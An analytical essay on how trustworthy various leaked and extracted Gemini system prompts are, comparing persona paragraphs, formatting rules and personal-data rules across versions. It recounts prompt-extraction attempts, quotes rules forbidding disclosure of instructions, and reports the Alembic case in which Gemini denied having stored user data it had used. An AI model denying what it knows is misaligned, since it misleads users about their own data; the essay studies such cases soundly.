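*Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025) appeared on 27 August 2025, the day after Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana. The blogger had asked for the prompt, received a long answer in several segments, and couldn't tell whether it was real. The answer describes an assistant that passes requests for pictures to a separate image model by writing a short tag, and that must not refuse on moral or safety grounds because a different system checks the images.

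The tag is missing from the blog post, which leaves gaps in the sentences. The fuller copy that Nguyen posted in *Gemini 2.5 Image Preview* includes it. The blog's software probably treated the tag as web page code and hid it. A text can lose pieces even after it has been extracted accurately.

The blogger was right to be cautious, but the text looks mostly genuine. Invented prompts tend to be full of general safety advice and phrases like "helpful and harmless". This one orders the assistant to suspend its own judgement, includes three nearly identical bans on particular ways of starting a refusal, and forbids the assistant to explain that its purpose is to be "helpful and harmless". Google would have had little reason to write that last persona instruction unless the model already tended to describe itself that way.

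Jim the AI Whisperer's *Gemini 2.5 Flash / Nano Banana 系统提示词泄露* reports a later extraction with nearly the same wording. Gemini titled that conversation automatically, which suggests that the prompt came from the Gemini app and that Google wrote it. The article also proposes showing Gemini the text and having it signal whether this is its system prompt. This check is much weaker evidence than the matching wording, because a model inclined to agree would also approve a good forgery. It would need controls, such as the same text with one rule reversed, and many trials in random order.

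Some copies of the prompt contain additions. The archive page *Gemini 2.5 Flash* turns the prompt into a guide and adds principles such as "Be a Router, Not a Judge". That phrase doesn't appear in the other copies, and quoting it as Google's instruction would misattribute the archive's wording.

A quite different text has also been called Nano Banana's system prompt. Willison (2025), in *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, transcribed a garbled passage that another developer had obtained, and wrote that it "appears to leak" parts of the prompt. The passage calls for a detailed caption of the picture and bans words such as "breathtaking", whereas the August text tells the assistant that it needn't describe the image at all. Both texts could be real if Google uses one prompt for the chat assistant and another for a component that rewrites requests,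 so the difference between them doesn't show that either is fake.

### Tool instructions from Gemini 3.1 Pro

In 2026 a user of Google's developer forum reported that a variant of Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered a simple greeting with thousands of tokens of text, including instructions for using tools, invented conversations between a user and an assistant, and pieces of code for web pages and Python programs. The forum user thought the text might be the model's system prompt or its training examples.

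The variant is designed to choose tools better, and in particular to avoid overusing a general command-line tool when a more suitable one is available, according to OpenRouter's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview Custom Tools* (2026). Google could plausibly have produced that behaviour with instructions and worked examples in a prompt, or by training the model on similar examples. Worked examples don't show which method Google used, because the published Gemini CLI prompt also has them, and Google recommends that developers always include some.

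A model produces text in the same way whether it is copying from the context window or reciting from its weights, and the output doesn't show which it did. The problem is worse for models trained to work as agents. Their training examples may include entire conversations that begin with a system prompt, so a model could output a real system prompt, including tools and rules, that was not in its context window.

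The text could also have come from the software between the user and the model. This user had reached Gemini through OpenCode, a third-party coding agent, with an extra plug-in. Coding agents supply their own prompts and tool descriptions, and the tools in the output, for running commands and for searching and editing files, are the sort that OpenCode would describe. A similar case had appeared earlier in *Gemini 3 Pro responses showing &lt;system_reminder&gt;*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, where a reply explained that internal system instructions were leaking into Gemini's answers. In a third-party editor, such instructions may well be the editor's own.

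Other faults in Gemini 3.1 Pro don't settle the question either. Carlos01, in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, reported that the model had exposed its reasoning in Antigravity, Google's coding product, including a "critical instruction" about which tools to use. The model then repeated "Done" and similar phrases for hundreds of lines. A reply on Google's behalf said the company had escalated the problem but didn't say where the instruction came from. Users in *Gemini 3.1 pro repeats the EXACT SAME "Prioritizing Specific Tools" paragragh* saw the same passage about tools in every reasoning trace. One of them guessed that Google had added it deliberately in an update. The repetition could come from a line in the prompt or from training.

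Sometimes the output doesn't resemble a prompt. In *Gemini Pro leaking internal Python unit tests / SchemaNode code instead of responding*, a subscriber described getting fragments of software tests from the Gemini web app, even in new chats and from a different account. A chat assistant's instructions are unlikely to contain software tests, so memorised code or a fault on Google's servers is a more likely explanation.

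The user who reported the tool instructions could have narrowed down their source by recording the text that OpenCode sends to Google. If the same passages appear in that record, the client supplied them. Otherwise, comparing several failures would help, because a fixed prompt should produce the same examples each time, while memorised training material would probably vary. But the user reported only one failure and didn't test the standard model in the same session. The report shows at most that Gemini 3.1 Pro output material about using tools. The user's description mentions nothing about the model's name, tone or character, so it is very weak evidence of persona instructions, wherever the material came from.

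## The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 web app prompts, with and without a written personality

A prompt archived under Gemini 2.0 Flash calls Gemini "an AI collaborator" and gives it "golden rules" for its behavior. Texts attributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro contain hardly any personality instructions. If all of these texts were genuine, complete and from the same product, they would amount to a natural experiment in which Google removed the personality from the prompt and users could have noticed whether Gemini's manner changed. The golden rules prompt is probably genuine, but the other conditions are much harder to establish.

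### Which text belongs to which model

The EliFuzz archive shows its Gemini texts on a single page with no headings between them. A list of titles at the top begins with Gemini 2.0 Flash Webapp, Gemini 2.5 Pro Webapp and Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model. The texts seem to follow the order of the list, since the third names Gemini Diffusion in its first sentence and the fourth is the April 2024 text with the rules on opinions and self-awareness. The first text contains the golden rules, so they belong to 2.0 Flash. The second, for 2.5 Pro, has only guidelines for answering, searching and formatting. These two texts open with the same three sentences, so a reader could easily miss the break and credit Gemini 2.5 Pro with the golden rules.

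Neither title has a date. EliFuzz (2025) created the collection, *Awesome System Prompts*, on 20 July 2025, and its index of 25 September lists the 2.5 Pro prompt but not the 2.0 Flash one. The 2.0 Flash prompt therefore probably entered the archive after that, at least seven months after the model's latest update, which Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* dates to February 2025. The text itself may be much older. The archive doesn't record who obtained it or how.

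### What the golden rules ask for

The rules fall into five groups. Several resemble Google's public statement of its aims, *Our approach to the Gemini app*.

| Heading in the prompt | What the prompt asks for | Nearest match on Google's public page |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative and situationally aware | Keep the conversation going until the user is clearly done, and take earlier turns into account | "Collaborator" is one of Gemini's roles, and it may ask a follow-up question to show curiosity |
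| Trustworthy and efficient | Give the most relevant information quickly, without repetition, tangents or "enthusiastic introductions", and admit to not knowing something | Google tries to be clear about why Gemini can't answer |
| Knowledgeable and insightful | Bring topics to life with ideas and facts that users can't easily find | "Not just useful, but fun" |
| Warm and vibrant | Be friendly, caring and considerate "when appropriate", and don't patronise or sound judgmental | "Genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant", and no judgment of the user's point of view |
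| Open minded and respectful | Keep a balanced perspective, take an interest in other opinions and explore several angles | Give a range of views when a user asks for an opinion |

The list follows an instruction to "show rather than tell", meaning that Gemini should act on the rules instead of describing them. In an invented example, a user writes, "train cancelled AGAIN, how do I get to Leeds by 6". Gemini would follow the instruction by giving the next connection and perhaps mentioning the refund, whereas it might break it by beginning, "I understand how frustrating this is, and as your friendly collaborator I'm here to help!" If Gemini follows this instruction, asking it to describe its personality is a poor way to check the prompt, and its ordinary replies would be better evidence.

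A separate section on style has instructions to match the tone and mood implied by the user's question, use the active voice, order ideas logically and vary the sentences. Matching the user's mood can conflict with being warm and vibrant, since a furious user presumably shouldn't get a furious reply, nor a grieving user a vibrant one. The words "when appropriate" allow some discretion, but the prompt doesn't rank the rules. Gemini is also supposed to be efficient and keep the conversation going, which might produce a short answer followed by an offer of more help.

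### What the "warm and vibrant" match shows

The words "warm" and "vibrant" appear together, in the same order, both in the prompt and on Google's page. Almost anyone writing a personality for an assistant would include "warm", but "vibrant" is less common, so the match is unlikely to be chance. The simplest explanation is that Google's staff wrote both texts from a shared description of Gemini's character.

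However, the public page is old enough for an invented prompt to have borrowed from it. The page says that Gems, customised versions of Gemini, are coming "soon", so it predates their release in August 2024, which is also the knowledge cutoff Google gives for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could have seen the page in training and used its language in a prompt it made up, and a human forger could have read the page at any time. Even a model that had never seen the page might have learned to call itself warm and vibrant, because Google says that it trains Gemini towards the behaviour described there. The match is therefore evidence only against invention by a person or model that knew nothing of Google's plans for Gemini.

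Some differences between the texts make borrowing less likely. A forger working from the page would probably have copied "genuine" and "curious", which come before "warm", and perhaps "fun", but the prompt contains none of these words. Nothing on the page suggests the prompt's ban on "enthusiastic introductions", which is slightly at odds with "vibrant". Like the ban on "Okay, I will now..." in Gemini CLI, it looks like an attempt to correct a habit someone had seen in the model.

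The best evidence that the golden rules text is genuine is its rules on LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. They forbid LaTeX in ordinary prose and give as examples "resumes, letters, essays, CVs", an odd list because a resume and a CV are nearly the same thing. *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page in another archive, has the same four items in the same order, followed by cooking and weather. Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't have learned the list from a leaked Gemini 3 prompt, which appeared more than a year after the model's knowledge cutoff. A person could have copied the list, since the golden rules text may have reached its archive after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, but someone faking a prompt for an outdated model probably wouldn't have taken such care.

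The search command also contains a space where Python doesn't allow one, apparently the same kind of error as the doubled "Google Maps" in the forum text from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

These details are better evidence for the formatting and tool rules than for the personality, because someone could have added an invented personality to real technical instructions. Nothing in the text suggests that anyone did, and the golden rules most likely came from Google with the rest. Their exact wording is less certain without a second, independent extraction.

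### The 2.5 Pro text with only guidelines

The second text on the EliFuzz page names Gemini and its maker and calls it "helpful", but describes no other personality. It tells the model to cover every part of a question, answer in the user's language and rephrase its sources instead of copying them. It also asks for thorough answers, even if they go beyond the question. The golden rules tell Gemini to avoid tangents, so the two prompts would have opposite effects on the length of its answers.

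*Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page in the same archive as the Gemini 3 Pro text, has the same opening and most of the same guidelines. Both copies include a German example with the phrase "im 2020", an error in standard German, where the usual form is "2020" or "im Jahr 2020". The example calls a tool named Google Search, but the second copy describes tools named concise_search and browse. Google probably pasted an old example into a prompt with new tools, and the mismatch suggests that the shared text is genuine.

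It may not come from the Gemini app, though. The second copy requires the model to open search results at addresses beginning with "vertexaisearch", and Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for developers. The copy also gives the current time as 1 March 2026, more than three months after the release of Gemini 3. Google probably inserts these instructions when a developer turns on its search tool. That would explain the lack of personality, since developers usually want to supply their own.

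The label "Webapp" in the EliFuzz archive could mean either the Gemini app in a browser or Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. The origin of the golden rules prompt is also uncertain, since it has the same opening, including the peculiar sentence "I am going to ask you some questions." A written personality and a blank for the user's location make more sense in a consumer product, but they don't prove that the text came from one.

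### The tool rules of April 2025

The text that CL4R1T4S dates to 18 April 2025 is easier to place because it describes a screen with a chat box on the left and an editor on the right. This is Canvas, a feature of the Gemini app for working on documents and code. Most of the text is about what goes into the editor. For example, buttons in games should have shadows and gradients, arcade games should use a particular font, and a chess game should have all its pieces on the board.

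The prompt contains a little guidance on tone. Gemini should use a "friendly, conversational tone" when it introduces a document and when it closes with a summary and suggestions. It must also avoid the word "Immersive", apparently an internal name for these documents. No instruction sets the tone of an ordinary chat, such as a question about a sore knee or a bad day at work. If Gemini was just as friendly in those chats, something other than these instructions must have caused it.

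That argument requires a complete text, and the copies of this one are visibly damaged. In a mirror of the archive from June 2025, four tools have headings but no descriptions, one sentence stops where a web address should follow, and the last line breaks off in the middle of a list of programming languages. A fuller copy includes the rest of the list and the tool descriptions. It also calls the fourth tool "content_fetcher", where the mirror has "Workspace", so someone either edited the file or extracted the prompt again. Neither copy has a personality section, but a paragraph about warmth could have been lost in copying, as the tool descriptions were.

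The forum text from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is also incomplete. The version in *System instruction* breaks off inside a web address, while it is still explaining Google Maps. The surviving part contains nothing about personality, but the missing part might, so the text can't be reliably compared with the golden rules, which are from the same generation.

### Dumps with a summary of the user

In November 2025, Hacker News users debated an article that accused Gemini of using stored personal data and then covering it up. In the thread, which frontpage reproduces, a user called spijdar described obtaining almost 3,000 words of hidden text about themselves. The text began with messages from recent conversations, followed by a summary based on the past year. It also included more than 30 facts with dates and labels, including a label that marked a fact as prohibited. One entry recorded that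 spijdar wanted to install the operating system NetBSD on a particular small computer.

The personal facts are unusually good evidence that Gemini was reading real stored text, because they include detail no model could have guessed and spijdar could compare the entries with their own chat history. The instructions around them are less certain, because a model could read real facts and still garble or invent the rules for using them. Misspellings such as "contein" and "low-signol" show that the copy isn't exact. spijdar thought the text was authentic but couldn't rule out hallucination, and couldn't repeat the result a few hours later.

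The instructions don't describe Gemini's tone, but some limit what it may say about its memory. If a user has asked it to forget something, for example, it must refuse in general terms to discuss the subject, without repeating the original information. Another rule, against mentioning the label "user_context", was meant to prevent clumsy answers like "according to your user_context, you have a husky". Several people in the thread thought Gemini might have read this rule as a ban on admitting that it had the information at all, which would explain why it looked dishonest.

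Another dump from late 2025, attributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, contains formatting rules and a similarly worded summary of the user. It also lacks a personality section.

### The argument from missing persona text

When spijdar tried again, Gemini refused playfully, comparing the hidden text to "the kitchen's prep notes versus the final menu" and the request to asking to see the wires behind the wall. The part of the prompt that spijdar had obtained contains no instructions to make jokes or use everyday comparisons, which suggests that the playfulness came from post-training.

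The extracted text spijdar had was only part of the model's input, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A personality section could have been elsewhere in the prompt. The user's messages could also have set the tone, since models tend to match the style of a conversation, and the golden rules prompt includes an instruction to do so. Gemini's input may also have included saved preferences.

How much a missing section counts depends on how likely the extraction was to miss it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the real prompt has a personality section and that it doesn't. Let m be the chance that the extraction would leave the section out if it existed. After the reader sees an extraction without one, the probability that the section exists is

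m / (1 + m)

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the full prompt has a personality section, and let m be the chance that the extracted text would lack that section even if the prompt had one. Finding the section missing lowers the probability to about 9% if m is 0.1, but only to about 47% if m is 0.9, so its absence is strong evidence only when m is low. For a text that stops in the middle of a web address, m is probably high, especially if Google puts the personality near the end.

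*Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* reproduces only part of a Gemini 3 prompt. The output begins with a search for help with a differential equation, then jumps to "cooking, weather, etc.)". Those words end the LaTeX rule in *Gemini 3 Pro*, so everything before them is missing. A reader with only this fragment could not tell whether a description of Gemini's character came before it.

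The late 2025 dump attributed to 2.5 Pro has the same formatting rules and the same ban on revealing the instructions as the Gemini 3 Pro text, but it lacks that text's paragraph on personality. The dump may be part of a longer prompt whose personality section the extraction missed. It may equally be a complete prompt to which Google later added a personality.

Comparing the generations doesn't show whether the prompt or the training was responsible for a steady manner, because both would have changed together. Google reported that the 2.5 models had a better general tone than the 2.0 models and lectured users less. The texts could mean that Google wrote a personality for Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained it into Gemini 2.5 and then dropped it from the prompt. But that reading leaves the Gemini 3 paragraph unexplained, since Google would have had less reason to write a new personality if it had successfully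 moved the old one into training.

A better test would need at least two independent extractions from the Gemini app, made at about the same time, that begin and end at the same points. It would also need ordinary replies from the same period, ideally rated by people who didn't know which prompt produced them. The archived texts don't include such replies, so even the claim that Gemini kept a recognisable tone rests on users' impressions.

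## The Gemini 3 persona paragraph and its variants

The archived prompts for Gemini 3 and the models after it open with a short description of Gemini's character. At least four versions became public between late 2025 and May 2026. They share so much wording that they look like drafts of one text, but they would produce slightly different assistants. One calls for wit, one has Gemini match the user's formality, and only one forbids it to pretend to have feelings.

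### Four descriptions of the same assistant

The earliest version describes Gemini as a "thought partner". The archive pages *Gemini 3 Pro* and *Gemini 3 Flash* have the same paragraph, and both include a reminder that the year is 2025. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so the text probably dates from the last weeks of that year. A third archive page, *Gemini in Chrome*, covers the assistant built into Google's browser and gives the year as 2026 but no day.

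The other two versions have exact posting dates. On 21 May 2026, mkaramuk (2026) posted *Gemini System Prompt* on GitHub, which calls Gemini a "helpful assistant". Four days later, Coxxs (2026) posted a version that calls it a "personal AI collaborator", repeating a word from the golden rules prompt.

| | Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash, late 2025 | Gemini in Chrome, 2026 | mkaramuk's text, 21 May 2026 | Coxxs's text, 25 May 2026 |
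|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "Thought partner", empathetic, insightful and transparent | "Authentic, adaptive AI collaborator with a touch of wit" | "Helpful assistant" | "Personal AI collaborator" |
| Warmth | Balance warmth with intellectual honesty; acknowledge the user's feelings | Balance empathy with candour; validate feelings as a "supportive, grounded AI" | Balance empathy with candour; validate emotions but keep to the facts | As in Chrome, plus "warm and engaging and eager to help" |
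| Correcting the user | Politely correct significant misinformation, like a peer and not a lecturer | Correct significant misinformation "gently yet directly", like a peer and not a lecturer | Gently correct misconceptions | Correct significant misinformation "gently yet directly"; never lecture |
| Mirroring the user's tone | Subtly adapt tone, energy and humour | Subtly adapt tone, energy and humour | Mirror tone, formality, energy and humour | No instruction |
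| Honesty about being an AI | "Transparent", with no specific rule | Calls Gemini an AI, with no specific rule | Be honest about being an AI; don't feign experiences or feelings | Calls Gemini an AI, with no specific rule |

Most of the differences are small. "Balance empathy with candor" replaced "balance warmth with intellectual honesty" in all three texts from 2026, a change users are unlikely to notice. The change from acknowledging feelings to validating them could matter more. If a user is sure that a colleague's short email was an insult, Gemini could acknowledge the feeling by saying that the email sounds upsetting to receive. Validating the feeling comes closer to agreeing that the email was rude. The 21 May text follows "validate" with an instruction to stay grounded in fact, perhaps because someone at Google saw the same risk.

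The 21 May text also drops "significant", so Gemini should correct small mistakes as well as large ones. It drops "subtly" from the instruction on tone and adds formality to the list of things to copy, so a user who writes in slang would presumably get more slang back.

The most interesting difference is the rule against feigning experiences or feelings. If asked whether it liked a film, Gemini would have to avoid suggesting that it had watched it. The April 2024 text had similar rules about consciousness and emotion, but the model probably made that text up based on its usual behavior. If the 21 May text is genuine, it is much better evidence that Google has used the prompt to limit what Gemini claims about its inner life. The other three versions don't mention the subject, but post-training may already have discouraged Gemini from claiming feelings.

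Gemini in Chrome has further persona instructions outside its opening paragraph. It must not give a personal opinion or take a side on politics, religion or other matters of public dispute. It must also refuse to show its full reasoning to anyone who may be attempting distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Gemini should instead summarize its reasoning in a few sentences, in its normal tone, leaving out any backtracking and self-correction.

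All three archive pages are reworked copies. The Flash page splits the persona paragraph in two and puts half of it into the first person, so that "I am a capable and genuinely helpful AI thought partner" runs into "Your goal is". The Pro page has a bigger problem, because it seems to combine two prompts with conflicting instructions. Gemini must summarise its system instructions when asked but never discuss them, and must keep bold type for headings but also use it for key phrases. The persona paragraph reads the same on both pages, so its wording is probably close to the original, but the two pages come from one archive and can't count as independent.

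Coxxs's text gives some outside support to the Chrome version because both contain distinctive phrases such as "supportive, grounded AI". However, Coxxs did not say where the text came from and could have seen the Chrome version first.

### Two texts in four days

mkaramuk explained the 21 May text in a Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces. It was a spontaneous dump, meaning that Gemini put it out without being asked. mkaramuk had asked an ordinary question about personal data in a connected music app, and Gemini produced the instructions before explaining that it couldn't do what mkaramuk wanted. mkaramuk then copied by hand the part that looked like a system prompt, which lost the line breaks, and thought the result was probably incomplete. Another user in the thread had seen something similar from Gemini in Gmail, where the instructions appeared in place of an answer.

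Several people doubted that the prompt was real. One wrote that such posts appear every other week and always turn out to be hallucinations, and another that there was no evidence the prompt was real. The second objection was fair, because at that point there was little evidence besides mkaramuk's word. A commenter on GitHub argued that the text had to be a hallucination because it contained no safety rules. This is a poor argument, because such rules are more typical of invented prompts and, as another commenter pointed out, Google also uses separate filters. That commenter guessed that the prompt belonged to a tool such as AI Studio, but the long rules on personal data fit the consumer app better.

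Better evidence comes from the larger GitHub archive. Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Web 端官方系统提示词与交互组件规范* (2026) reprints the archive's prompt for the paid web version of Gemini 3.1 Pro and dates the source to 18 May, three days before mkaramuk's post. The persona paragraph matches mkaramuk's word for word. Tabbit apparently condensed later parts of the prompt, which are shorter in its copy.

The two May texts also support each other, though they disagree in several places.

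| Part of the prompt | mkaramuk, 21 May | Coxxs, 25 May | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | One paragraph | Numbered guidelines, including one on tone | A few shared phrases |
| Mathematics | One rule, with a new line about spaces | An older wording, in two versions | Same rule, same odd examples |
| Advice on layout | A long paragraph | A short paragraph, as in the Gemini 3 Flash text | Different |
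| Formatting list | Seven entries | Seven entries | Word for word, apart from lost symbols |
| Ban on revealing the instructions | Present | Present | Word for word |
| Follow-up questions | Two rules | Two rules | Word for word |
| Current year | Absent | 2026 | Only on 25 May |
| User data | Five steps | Absent | Only on 21 May |
| Search and safety | Absent | Present | Only on 25 May |

The rules on follow-up questions are the best evidence that both texts descend from a real prompt. Both contain "other SI's", apparently short for system instructions, and "follow-questions", evidently meaning follow-up questions. Two people or two models inventing prompts separately would not make the same slips. The line about the current year is much weaker evidence, because any developer's prompt might contain it. Tabbit's *Break an Agent task down with structured prompting* notes that Google recommends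 the line to developers in its public guide.

These rules also changed how Gemini ends its responses. Under the Gemini 3 Flash text from late 2025 and the Chrome text, Gemini should end with an offer such as "Would you like me to..." whenever relevant. Under the May rules, it should add nothing after a factual answer, a translation or any other self-contained task. It may ask one question if the request is broad, unclear or seeks advice, but when in doubt it should not ask. For example, someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol should get only the number. Users would probably notice this change more readily than the difference between a thought partner and a collaborator.

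Coxxs's copy keeps most of its line breaks, but none separates the guideline on tone from the second version of the mathematics rule, or the follow-up rules from an order not to use Google Search "for this prompt". The breaks are probably missing because software joins blocks that Google stores separately. It may choose some of these blocks, such as the order about search, for each message.

That would also explain why the mathematics rule appears twice. The new persona guidelines would have come with their own short version of the rule, and the standard version would still follow because nobody had removed it. If this is right, Google can swap the persona block without changing the rest of the prompt.

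The safety block in Coxxs's text refers Gemini to a "Sensitive Topics Response Framework" that appears nowhere in the text. The Chrome page has a framework of that name. Either Coxxs's text is incomplete or Google left in a reference to something it had removed.

### Why the May texts differ

The two personas most likely belong to different models. Tabbit's copy ties the "helpful assistant" to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google was adding 3.5 Flash to the Gemini app at about this time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a model card from May 2026, lists the app among the places where the model was available, and Google's *Gemini 3.5* announced that everyone would get it there. By early June the archive listed separate prompts for 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, according to the software directory MeshKore. Coxxs's text might belong to 3.5 Flash. Comparing it with the archive's prompt for that model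 would test this, since a match on "personal AI collaborator" would be hard to explain otherwise.

There is reason for doubt, though, because Google used the same "thought partner" paragraph for Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash in 2025, so two models can share a persona. Neither mkaramuk nor Coxxs named the model.

Account settings could explain the rules on user data. mkaramuk had connected an app and asked about personal data, which is when Gemini would need such rules. According to a Google help page that a commenter quoted in the Hacker News thread on frontpage, personalisation was unavailable in November 2025 to people under 18, to work and school accounts, and to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Coxxs may have had personalisation switched off. But Coxxs's text still includes an instruction to take into account "what you know about the user", which would be odd for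 an account with no stored data. Settings also don't obviously explain the change from "assistant" to "collaborator".

Google could also have been running an experiment that gave different users different personas on the same model. Companies often do this, and the repeated mathematics rule looks like a block someone added quickly. But nothing in either text marks it as a test. Establishing that there was one would require two people to get different personas on the same day with the same model and settings, and the two May posts are far from showing that.

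Partial output could explain any passage that appears in only one of the texts, such as the safety block or the user-data rules. It can't explain why the personas differ, because both texts begin with "You are Gemini" and then continue with different paragraphs.

The remaining explanation is that the text was copied. A Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt was already public by early April, when AIToolly's *System Prompt Leaks* (2026) listed it among the archive's contents. A model could have found the text on the web, or mkaramuk could have pasted it. But a question about a music app gives Gemini no reason to look up its own leaked prompt, and mkaramuk's copy has details missing from Tabbit's, including a long list of sensitive subjects. The text could still have been copied from the archive's original file. In that case there would be one independent source for the text instead of two, and the archive's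 copy would still need an explanation.

The evidence suggests that the persona differs between prompts because they come from different models, and that the user-data rules differ because of different settings. The 21 May text seems to be among the more trustworthy Gemini prompts, and Coxxs's seems slightly less trustworthy because nobody knows how it was obtained.

When 3.1 Pro replaced 3 Pro in the app, some users found that it had less personality and empathy, according to TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again*. The 3.1 Pro persona is plainer than the earlier one. It drops "thought partner", "empathetic" and "warmth", and adds "straightforward". But the model had also changed, and the dated copies of the plainer persona are from three months after the launch, so the users may have noticed a new prompt, new training or both.

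### Using personal data without mentioning it

More than half of the 21 May text concerns what Gemini may do with stored information about the user. Some of these instructions are privacy rules, while others are persona instructions because they determine whether Gemini comes across as a program consulting a file or as someone who knows the user.

Google had been building towards this since at least August 2025, when it launched "personal context", which lets Gemini learn from earlier conversations, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) reported. In January 2026 Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* described a system that uses personal data from Gmail, Photos and other services in Gemini's answers. A person's data is far too large and scattered to give the model all at once, which Google calls the context packing problem.

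The rules in mkaramuk's text deal with what happens once some of that data has reached the model. They have five steps.

1. Decide whether personal data would improve the answer. It might for recommendations, advice and planning. It wouldn't for a plain matter of fact, and then Gemini must not use any.
2. Select the data. A fact must be about the subject of the question, and Gemini should check the user's latest corrections first. It may not carry preferences from one part of life to another or combine facts to narrow down a suggestion. Health, religion, sexual orientation, politics, finances and a dozen other sensitive subjects are off limits unless the user explicitly asks.
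3. Use the fact as it stands, without drawing conclusions from it, and include some options that go beyond it.
4. Work the fact into the answer without mentioning it.
5. Check the answer against the rules, silently, and rewrite it if it fails.

In an invented example, a user asks for somewhere to take friends for a birthday dinner. Gemini has stored that she is vegetarian, works as an accountant and recently asked about panic attacks. It may use only the first fact, because the second belongs to another part of her life and the third is sensitive. Gemini might then suggest two places with good vegetarian menus and another that she wouldn't have thought of. It must not begin with "Since you're vegetarian", because the fourth step bans that phrase, along with "Based on..." and "You've mentioned...". The stated goal is to "mimic natural human familiarity, where context is understood, not announced".

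There is a sensible case for the rule, which a good friend would also follow. Commenters in the November 2025 thread pointed out that people paste Gemini's answers into messages or read them with someone else in the room. A reply that opened with facts about the user could embarrass them, and users would tire of hearing in every reply that Gemini remembers their diet.

But people may not know that Gemini remembers things, as they know their friends do. Google switched the feature on by default when it extended memory of past chats to all users in Canada, and its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* compared the result to working with "a partner who's already up to speed". A user who never looked at the settings might think a well-chosen restaurant came from good judgement rather than from memory of past chats.

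Silence also makes mistakes harder to correct. Perhaps the woman in the example isn't vegetarian and once asked for a recipe for a guest who was. If Gemini said "Since you're vegetarian", she could correct it. Otherwise, she would get slightly unsuitable suggestions for months without knowing why. The second step relies on a record of users' corrections, but the fourth step makes users less likely to correct Gemini.

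Google tells users that its thinking model summarises how Gemini personalises responses and can show when it used their personal context. The leaked rule doesn't contradict this, because the summary can appear alongside an answer that doesn't mention the personal context. Users then have to check the summary to learn that it was used.

The fourth step has an exception that lets Gemini give the source of a fact if the user explicitly asks. The same prompt also forbids it to reveal or discuss its instructions under any circumstances. If the user asked, "How did you know I don't eat meat?", Gemini could tell her that she had mentioned it in March. If she then asked why it hadn't said so earlier, an honest answer would have to mention the rule, which the prompt forbids. The instruction to be honest about its "AI nature" keeps Gemini from posing as a person but doesn't cover what it discloses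 about her data.

### The dispute over a tool called Alembic

The Hacker News debate of November 2025 began with an article by a developer who goes by JakaJancar, titled "I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up". According to the excerpts and summary in *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar had asked Gemini a basic programming question. At the end of an otherwise unremarkable answer, Gemini mentioned that JakaJancar had used Alembic, a tool for managing changes to databases. When JakaJancar asked about this, Gemini denied having access to personal information.

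JakaJancar then opened the summary of Gemini's reasoning, which the app shows under "Show thinking". Commenters on frontpage quoted the summary's conclusion that Gemini "cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence". JakaJancar later clarified that the accusation was against Gemini in that one conversation, not Google.

Nobody in the debate disputed that Gemini had used stored data, but people disagreed about why it denied having any. Some called it a bug, and others suspected a badly worded instruction. One suggested that Gemini might have been instructed not to mention its stored data unless the user brought it up, and might not have treated a question about its previous answer as bringing it up. The condition in spijdar's dump was similar. Gemini could use its summary of the user if the user asked for background or named the label.

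The apparent confession in the reasoning summary is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model writes its reasoning in the same way as its answers and can get either wrong. When one commenter asked Gemini about a rabbit on the lawn, its reasoning called the rabbit a "charming sight", though Gemini couldn't see it. So the summary can't establish why Gemini denied having the data. It does mention rules, and spijdar's dump contains rules of that kind, so an instruction to be discreet very probably existed. It is much more doubtful that the instruction required an outright denial.

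The denial would clearly have breached the text of 21 May 2026, because JakaJancar had asked where the information came from, and the exception covers that question. Google may have added the exception after complaints like this one, or it may already have been in a part of the prompt that spijdar didn't obtain, and Gemini failed to follow it. We can't tell which from the two texts, because both are probably incomplete.

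### What the Flash fragment leaves out

*Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* contains a fragment that Gemini 3 Flash output spontaneously, starting partway through the LaTeX rule. Such an incomplete text could easily mislead someone about the persona. Because this user was on the free tier, a reader might conclude that Google gives a persona only to paying customers, or that the free version's friendliness comes entirely from training.

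The archive's page for *Gemini 3 Flash* suggests otherwise. It has the same block of facts for answering questions about Gemini's abilities, formatting list and ban on revealing the instructions, along with the "thought partner" paragraph. The two texts differ as prompts from two real accounts would. The archive's text describes a paid account with 1,000 images and three videos a day, while the fragment describes a free account with 100 images and two videos. Someone inventing or copying a prompt would have had little reason to change the numbers.

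In both of the May texts, the persona comes first and the rule on mathematics follows immediately. The fragment starts near the end of that rule, as it would if the opening had been cut off. In mkaramuk's text, the persona and the part of the rule that the fragment lacks come to only about 130 words of a long prompt, but cutting them would remove everything about Gemini's character.

This break is obvious because the text starts mid-sentence. If the output had lost another dozen words, it would have started with the block on Gemini's abilities and looked like a complete prompt with no persona. We don't know whether the free version had the same persona as the paid one. The fragment independently supports the other parts of the archive's text, but not the persona paragraph.

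Cuts at the end of a prompt are harder to spot. mkaramuk's text ends with the last item of a checklist and doesn't look cut off. But Tabbit says the archive's version of the 3.1 Pro prompt also contains rules for building interactive diagrams, which mkaramuk's copy lacks. Either Gemini stopped reproducing the prompt early, the hand copying missed the rules, or Google didn't include them for that account.

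### After May 2026

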